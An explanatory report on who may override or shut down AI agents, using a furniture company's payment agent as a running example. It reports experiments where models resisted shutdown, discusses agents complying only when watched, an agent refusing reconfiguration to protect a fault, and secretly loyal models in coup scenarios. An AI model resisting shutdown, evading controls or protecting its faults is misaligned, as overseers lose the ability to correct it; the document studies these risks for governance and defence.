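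This arrangement also avoids some difficulties of the off-switch game, because the agent doesn't have to calculate whether stopping is worthwhile. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, compares an agent to his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting it has found but drops it when asked. The dog's preference depends on whether he has made the request. A machine could be given a similar priority by ranking its objectives so that no amount of success on a lower one can make up for failure on a higher one. If obeying stop commands ranked above paying invoices, paying a thousand invoices on time would never justify ignoring one command. *The Oversight Game* (2025) credits Nayebi with proving that such a design can meet formal conditions for corrigibility without requiring the machine to be uncertain about its goal.

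Strict priority can make an AI system less useful, though. Thorstad argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem can considerably reduce a model's performance, and that developers should establish how serious resistance to shutdown is before they accept that loss. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found a similar drawback in their own approach, because a robot that is too unsure of what people want does little useful work.

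### Where this arrangement breaks down

Some orders to stop one activity actually redirect the agent. "Stop checking invoices against purchase orders" removes a safeguard, and "stop paying everyone except this supplier" tells the agent whom to pay. If the model accepts any instruction containing the word "stop", a dishonest clerk can steer the agent. The company should count only a halt of the whole agent as a stop, and treat every partial stop as an order that requires the relevant credential. If a full halt could kill someone, as with a ventilator, the model can't safely accept that order from everyone either.

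The wording of a stop instruction can also affect whether a model complies, and an unqualified person is less likely to know the right words. In shutdown experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, models from 2025 worked through maths problems and learned partway that requesting the next problem would shut them down. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models resisted 88% to 95% of the time. Telling them to allow the shutdown reduced this to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Google DeepMind researchers later told three leading models exactly how to shut themselves down, by continuing to request the next problem, and the resistance disappeared.

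Thorstad concludes that these results are weak evidence that a model would resist a clear request in a dangerous situation. They are still a good reason for Ben to press the stop button, which cuts off the agent's access to the bank, instead of writing to the agent.

Cutting off access works only if the agent can't get around it. Surapani and colleagues point out that access control researchers assume an agent will respect properly placed external controls, while AI safety researchers study agents that may reason about their constraints and comply only when someone is watching. Neither group states which guarantees it can expect from the other. A company could therefore rely on its access system because the model seems obedient, while the model's developer relies on companies to have good access systems. To reduce this risk, the furniture company could test the model and its access system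 together by giving a copy of the agent a task that it can finish only by ignoring a stop, and leaving a spare bank login where the agent might find it.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a disagreement over whether training can produce lasting obedience. Paul Christiano has argued that if developers reward deference and penalise attempts to avoid shutdown, corrigibility may become stable, because a mostly corrigible system would help them correct its remaining faults. Others fear that training could instead produce systems that behave well to protect different goals. No result has settled the question, so a company should not depend on the model's disposition alone.

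Letting a model decline harmful orders also causes problems. It can refuse only the orders it recognises as harmful. For example, the Waymo car that passed a school bus in Austin acted on a false answer from a person whose job was to advise it. A model may also mistake a correct order for a harmful one, such as an instruction to send $480,000 when it doesn't know that the purchasing manager agreed to pay for a year's timber in advance. The company can reduce the damage by having the agent hold the payment, explain its objection and let a second qualified person decide.

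Reconfiguration is the hardest case, because it is both a new order and a correction. Suppose a faulty agent has learned to value paying invoices quickly above paying them correctly, and two engineers order a change that would make it check every invoice. The change is harmful by the agent's standards, so a general right to refuse harmful orders would let it protect its fault. This is the same problem as Carey's reversed sign, here in a system that accepts every request to stop. The engineers could stop the agent, but they could not get it to cooperate with the repair.

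A narrower right to refuse would let the agent refuse to carry out harmful acts in the outside world, but not refuse changes to itself. The agent could still object to a change, which might alert the engineers to a mistake. This fits Soares and colleagues' definition of a corrigible system as one that lets its programmers alter it as well as turn it off. But the agent would also accept a change from two qualified engineers who wanted to use it for fraud. Since their credentials would be valid, protection against them has to come from whoever appointed them and can remove them.

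## Who appoints the people with override power and who can remove them

The two dishonest engineers could pass every competence test the furniture company sets, because anyone who understands the agent well enough to repair it also knows how to make it steal. Whether they have a right to give the order is a separate question of legitimacy, which depends on who appointed them, under what rules, and who can call them to account.

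Suppose the finance director wants the agent to pay his brother's firm for timber that never arrived. Ana, the veto clerk, would catch this, but the director hired her, sets her pay and can remove her from the role the same day. He could replace her with someone equally skilled but more willing to approve the payment, and the access system would record only that a certified veto clerk had approved it.

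The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires companies listed in the US to have a committee of independent directors appoint, pay and oversee the outside auditor, so the managers whose accounts the auditor checks can't replace it on their own. The furniture maker could likewise have a board member outside the finance department appoint and remove Ana. A family firm where one owner gives all the orders has no such person. The owner can't steal from himself, but he can cheat suppliers or tax officials, and the bank and the courts have to protect them because no clerk he employs can.

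Suspending an overseer should be faster than dismissing her. If Ana's password leaks or she starts vetoing payments to extract favours, the IT administrator needs to suspend her permissions within minutes. The company can decide whether to dismiss her later, after a hearing before someone she has never overruled. It should make the agent hold all large payments while the post is empty. Otherwise the director could get large payments through unchecked by dismissing her, even if she won her job back a month later.

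### When someone seizes control

The same weakness exists at the scale of a country. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could let a small group seize power because the group would no longer need many people's cooperation. The Soviet coup of August 1991 collapsed within days, after special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament. A leader whose soldiers and officials were AI systems that obeyed him would not face that kind of refusal.

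"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three ways a small group could use AI to seize power. A head of state or company could openly replace staff with AI systems loyal only to them. Someone inside a developer could secretly train a model to be loyal to them, and the model might pass that loyalty on while helping to build its successors. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan, persuade and hack on a scale nobody else could match. Skilled overseers don't protect against any of these, and in the first case they help the leader seize power by keeping the systems working as the leader intends.

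*AI-enabled coups* mostly proposes remedies that spread control more widely. Developers would write rules against assisting coups, let outsiders audit models for hidden loyalties, and share powerful capabilities among several independent parties. Governments would buy from more than one provider. The paper is forecasting a risk, and no one has yet carried out such a coup. In the paper's online discussion, one commenter added that an attempt would make it easier for misaligned AI to take power for itself, because the plotters would have to trust the AI to seize power and could hardly use other people to control it at the same time.

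Anthropic's constitution is the most explicit about what a model should do when its normal chain of authority breaks down. If Claude has strong evidence that someone has stolen it, or that someone at Anthropic is training it without authorisation, it should withdraw its help and become passive. The same applies if Anthropic commits extreme misconduct through its official processes. Even then, Claude should not deceive, sabotage, copy itself elsewhere or resist retraining. A separate rule, which no instruction can override, forbids it to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize illegitimate and extreme control over society. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether people are gaining power openly and by a fair process, and whether anyone can still check or reverse that power.

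The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec prohibits using the company's models to conduct mass surveillance or erode participation in civic life. It gives much less guidance on how a model should behave once the wrong people are in charge.

Passivity is a compromise. A thief who holds a copy of the model can retrain it until it no longer objects, and under Anthropic's rules Claude should not fight back. But a model that resisted retraining whenever it judged its controllers illegitimate could judge wrongly, just as it could misjudge their competence. Withholding work does less damage if the judgement is mistaken. If a fraudster convinces the furniture company's agent that its owners have lost control, the agent halts the payment run, which is a nuisance, but the fraudster gets no money. The remaining protection has to come from keeping the model out of the thief's hands and requiring several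 people to agree before anyone retrains it.

### Who should issue the credential

Someone also has to decide who is qualified, and they can use that power to exclude people as well as to protect them. Each possible issuer of the qualification has a different reason to get the decision wrong.

| Issuer | What it knows best | What it gains | Whom it answers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | The work, the staff and what a mistake costs | Saves money by passing people quickly | Its owners, and anyone who can sue it |
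| Provider | The system's known faults and latest changes | Sells more if overseers seem easy to train, and can blame them for failures | Its customers and investors |
| Professional body | What good practice looks like across many employers | Higher pay for members if few people qualify | Mostly its own members |
| State | Accidents at every company, if it requires reports | Public credit for safety, and control over an industry | Voters and courts |

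Boeing's part in the 737 MAX training decision shows a risk with providers. The company knew more than anyone about the new function but had a financial reason to keep the training short. Professional bodies can have conflicts of interest too. In 2006 North Carolina's dental board, most of whose members were practising dentists, began ordering people who weren't dentists to stop offering teeth whitening. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the board could not claim the state's immunity from competition law unless the state actively supervised it.

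Bauer argues that a regulator can verify an overseer's ability no better than a client can, even though a government licence looks more impartial. That is true if the regulator only reads paperwork, but a regulator for AI overseers could also require tests in which faults are planted for the overseer to find, and rerun a sample of those tests itself. There is a precedent for regulators' involvement in testing, since the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission approves reactor operators' examinations.

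Insurers are a possible alternative because they pay when an overseer fails, but Bauer points out that their backing carries no information unless they also monitor the companies they cover. Insurers have also been leaving this market, with exclusions for generative AI taking effect in January 2026.

Dividing the job makes more sense than looking for one trustworthy issuer. The provider should have to disclose known faults and changes, because nobody else has that information. The employer can run the test on its own system, but someone with no stake in the result should mark it. If an agent pays a furniture maker's bills, the marker could be the company's outside accountant. The case for a state examiner is stronger when AI controls a ventilator or a chemical plant, because the people who would be hurt have no say in whom the operator employs.

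### What licensing has done in other jobs

Compulsory licences have a mixed record. In 2013, the economists Morris Kleiner and Alan Krueger found that about 29% of US workers needed a government licence for their job, and that having one was associated with roughly 18% higher pay. Voluntary certification, which leaves uncertified people free to do the work, had a much smaller effect on pay.

Kleiner and Evan Soltas compared occupations that some US states license and others don't. They estimated that licensing an occupation cut employment in it by about 29% and reduced the total benefit to workers and consumers by 12%. Customers valued licensed workers more, but the added value offset only about 80% of the higher prices they paid.

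There is little evidence that stricter licensing gets the public better work. Kleiner and Robert Kudrle found that new US Air Force recruits from states with stricter dental licensing did not have healthier teeth, although dentists in those states charged more. In another study, Kleiner and three colleagues found that stricter rules on what nurse practitioners may do without a doctor raised the price of a child's routine check-up by 3% to 16%, with no detectable effect on infant deaths or malpractice premiums.

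Losing qualified people matters especially for overrides. In the earlier worked example, letting only trained overseers use the stop was worse than letting everyone use it if a trained person was on duty less than about 57% of the time. A company that now has a trained person on duty 70% of the time would fall below that threshold, to about 50%, if it lost 29% of its overseers' hours.

Defenders of licensing reply that high-hazard work is different, because residents near a reactor can't compare operators by experience the way a customer can try another hairdresser after a bad cut. Some evidence supports them. D. Mark Anderson and colleagues studied US states and cities that began licensing midwives between 1900 and 1940, and found that the requirement reduced deaths among mothers by roughly 7%. Many midwives then had little formal training and the most common dangers were well understood,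 so a basic standard could exclude the worst practice.

Even when the stakes are high, lawmakers can choose a poor requirement. After a commuter aircraft crashed near Buffalo, New York, in 2009, Congress raised the experience most new airline co-pilots need to 1,500 flight hours, though both pilots in the crash already had more than that. Legislators who want to license AI overseers could easily make the same mistake by requiring a degree or a number of classroom hours, which are simple to write into law but poor measures of whether someone can spot a wrong payment. A voluntary certificate based on a good test would be a safer start for most businesses, with compulsory licences kept for systems that could kill bystanders.

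### Protecting the overseer

An overseer who stops a profitable system takes a personal risk. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 20% chance that the furniture company's sales agent is leaking customer data, which would cost $2 million. Stopping the agent for a day costs $50,000 in lost sales, so the company should want it stopped. But if a false alarm would cost the overseer a $5,000 bonus, stopping the agent has an expected personal cost of $4,000. If she says nothing and the leak is real, there is perhaps a 10% chance that someone finds out she stayed silent and she loses $50,000 in pay, so silence has an expected personal cost of only $1,000. The numbers are invented, but any company that punishes false alarms more reliably than missed problems gives its overseers the same reason to stay silent.

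Most existing protection covers people who report danger, so it may not help someone who presses stop before telling anyone. California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects employees who assess the risk of critical safety incidents if they disclose a catastrophic danger. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* lists whistleblower protection among the subjects of a 2026 federal draft.

European data protection law offers a closer model. Many organisations must appoint a data protection officer, who reports to the highest level of management. The organisation may not tell the officer how to do the job, or dismiss or penalise them for doing it. The AI Act requires that overseers have authority and support, but that requirement includes no equivalent ban. A company could write one into its contracts, along with a rule that stopping the system in good faith never counts against anyone.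 It would still need to be able to remove an overseer who is plainly bad at the job. The overseer's record of catching faults planted as tests is a fairer ground for removal than one expensive false alarm, because managers can't choose it after the event.

Companies can also appoint overseers mainly to have someone to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares such a person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The overseer protects the technology and its maker by taking the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. Her cases include Three Mile Island and Air France 447, where public accounts focused on the operators' errors even though confusing instruments and automation had helped cause them.

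The 2018 death of Elaine Herzberg, whom an Uber test car hit in Tempe, Arizona, partly fits the argument. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software never correctly identified her as a pedestrian crossing the road. Uber had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking during automated driving and had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. Prosecutors decided that Uber had no criminal liability. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She bore some of the blame, because she had been looking at her phone and accident investigators thought an attentive driver could probably have avoided the crash. But they also faulted Uber for doing too little about this predictable inattention.

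A company can use test results to assign blame more fairly. If certified clerks catch 80% of a certain kind of error, a clerk who faces 100 of them in a normal year will miss about 20. The company accepted those misses when it set the pass mark, so it should take responsibility for them. The clerk should be responsible for failures the standard didn't allow for, such as approving payments without opening them.

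### When the state blocks a model

A government that blocks a model overrides it for every user at once, as happened in June 2026 when the Commerce Department's order led Anthropic to withdraw two models. Members of Congress have since proposed giving that power a firmer legal basis. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Anthropic also circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October. The Next Web described the draft's terms in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

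| Proposal | Who decides | On what showing | Who supplies the expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | The government, through the new regulator | That the model is dangerous, with no binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organisations |
| MONITOR Act | The regulator | The developer must win approval before release | Independent verification organisations |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | The Commerce Secretary | That the model seems unacceptably dangerous; it must also meet government safety standards | Government evaluators inside the companies |
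| Anthropic's draft | A court, at the government's request | An imminent catastrophic risk | Evaluators, who would need no licence |

None of these proposals is law. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The FRONTIER Act had three sponsors from each party when it was introduced in July (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Obernolte, its leading Republican, has not formally joined the revised version. The SAFE AI draft has one Republican backer. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and members will have to reintroduce any bill it hasn't passed.

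The proposals differ most in what happens when nobody is sure whether a model is safe. The MONITOR Act keeps a model off the market until the regulator approves it, while Anthropic's draft lets it stay on the market until the government persuades a judge. If wrongly blocking a model costs *B* and wrongly allowing it costs *H*, the government should block it when the chance of disaster exceeds *B*/(*B* + *H*). If we assume, for illustration, that a needless delay costs $2 billion and a catastrophe costs $200 billion, that threshold is about 1%. A judge who took "imminent" to mean more likely than not would allow models with up to a 50% chance of disaster, about fifty times the threshold.

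But a low threshold gives officials more room for abuse, and governments have aims besides safety. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, an opinion essay, recounts how President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a threat to the supply chain in February 2026 and barred it from government contracts. Anthropic had refused to let the government use its product for domestic surveillance or for autonomous weapons beyond human control. An official with a grievance like that could also declare a company's next model unacceptably dangerous. The president can dismiss a Commerce Secretary at will, so the Secretary is a weak check on the president.

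Courts could provide that check after the Secretary acts. The Secretary could halt a model at once, but the order would lapse after two weeks unless a judge had seen the evidence and extended it. US federal courts already put a 14-day limit on restraining orders they issue without hearing the other side. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) promises that the SAFE AI Act will include due process and an emergency power for a "serious and immediate danger".

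Elected politicians have a mandate that experts lack, but they need experts' knowledge. In September, Schiff called himself "far from an expert" in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) and praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies. His own bill instead relies on outside verification organisations. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that supports the FRONTIER Act, argues for a competitive market of such verifiers, accountable for real-world outcomes. Competition could produce better tests, but if developers choose and pay the verifiers, it could also reward the most lenient ones.

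The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that because there are only about five frontier developers, a government-run assessment might be faster and more independent than a new private industry. It also warns that a requirement for approval is only as strong as the staff and tools of CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards. The SAFE AI draft comes closest to the government-run option, but it would give the Secretary emergency powers almost immediately, while most other measures would wait 18 months. If the embedded evaluators are among the delayed measures, the Secretary will be able to halt models well before the evaluators are in place to advise on when to do so. If the length of task AI can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, the rate METR reported in November 2026, it will double five times in those 18 months.

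The SAFE AI draft would also regulate more of a company's internal work than the others. Hashim and colleagues report that CAISI could limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require a set level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The override would then apply to research inside the developer's laboratory, before there was a product to block.

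A legal power to halt a model is useless if the developer can't carry out the order. The AI Kill Switch Act, a separate bill from July, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down those systems (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). Senator John Kennedy planned to introduce a kill-switch bill in September, when senators thought any AI bill was unlikely to advance (Stanciuc, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, 2026).

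### The argument over handing decisions to AI

All these proposals leave final authority with people. In November 2026, AI leaders argued publicly about whether people should keep it. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Proponents argue that if AI prevents disasters or cures diseases better than any person, refusing it control is irrational, or even unethical.

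Mills also quoted Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said in February that where lives or safety depend on a decision, "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He has also said that people will often want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

Anthropic's rivals had already begun to object, without naming the company. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman of OpenAI called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026).

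Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". He compared the question to old arguments for autocracy, which he said would be wrong even if an autocrat decided faster. He also accused rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" for repeating slogans about human control while building similar products (Mills (2026), *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with that criticism (Constantin (2026), *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). Axios, which published Mills's article, stood by it. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) noted that Amodei had not addressed his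 earlier remarks.

The two sides nearly agree on the stated principle. Amodei opposes letting AI govern society but not letting it finish a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. His February remark can be read as referring to tasks. The distinction is harder to apply when a task also involves governing, as when an AI decides bail and so exercises the state's power to lock someone up. Even if the AI made fewer mistakes than every judge in the city, defendants would still need someone to appeal to, and voters would need someone they could remove.

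On 30 November, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman went further, calling in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The more an AI's abilities exceed its overseers', the less useful their right to stop it becomes, because they can no longer tell when to use it.
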